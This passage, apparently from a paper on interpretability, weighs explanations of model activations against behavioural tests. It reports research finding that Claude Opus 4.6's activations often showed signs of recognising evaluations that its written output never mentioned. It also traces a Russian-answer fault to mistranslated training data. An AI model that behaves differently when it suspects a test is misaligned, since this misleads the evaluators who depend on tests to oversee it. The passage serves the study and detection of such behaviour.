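The language-model results also support giving explanations more weight than the pipeline does. A behavioural test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in use, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4% (2 of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations.

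The researchers could not observe directly whether the model believed it was in a test, so they changed things that should affect that belief. Signs that the model suspected a test became more common when the researchers pushed its activations towards a direction associated with testing, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, although the percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. A developer who sees such signs should doubt a good test result, though the outputs alone would give no reason to.

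Explanations can also lead to evidence of a fault's cause, while behavioural tests can show how often the fault occurs but not why. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

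In both cases the explanation gave a reason to distrust a model or a test, and further evidence then supported that distrust. Clearing a model on the basis of an explanation is much riskier, because the problem may be present even when the heatmap doesn't highlight the tag or the description contains nothing suspicious. It is therefore sensible to delay a release and investigate when an explanation is worrying, but not to let a reassuring explanation replace a behavioural test. The main exception is a model simple enough for its explanation to be exact, such as one whose class scores are weighted sums of known concepts.
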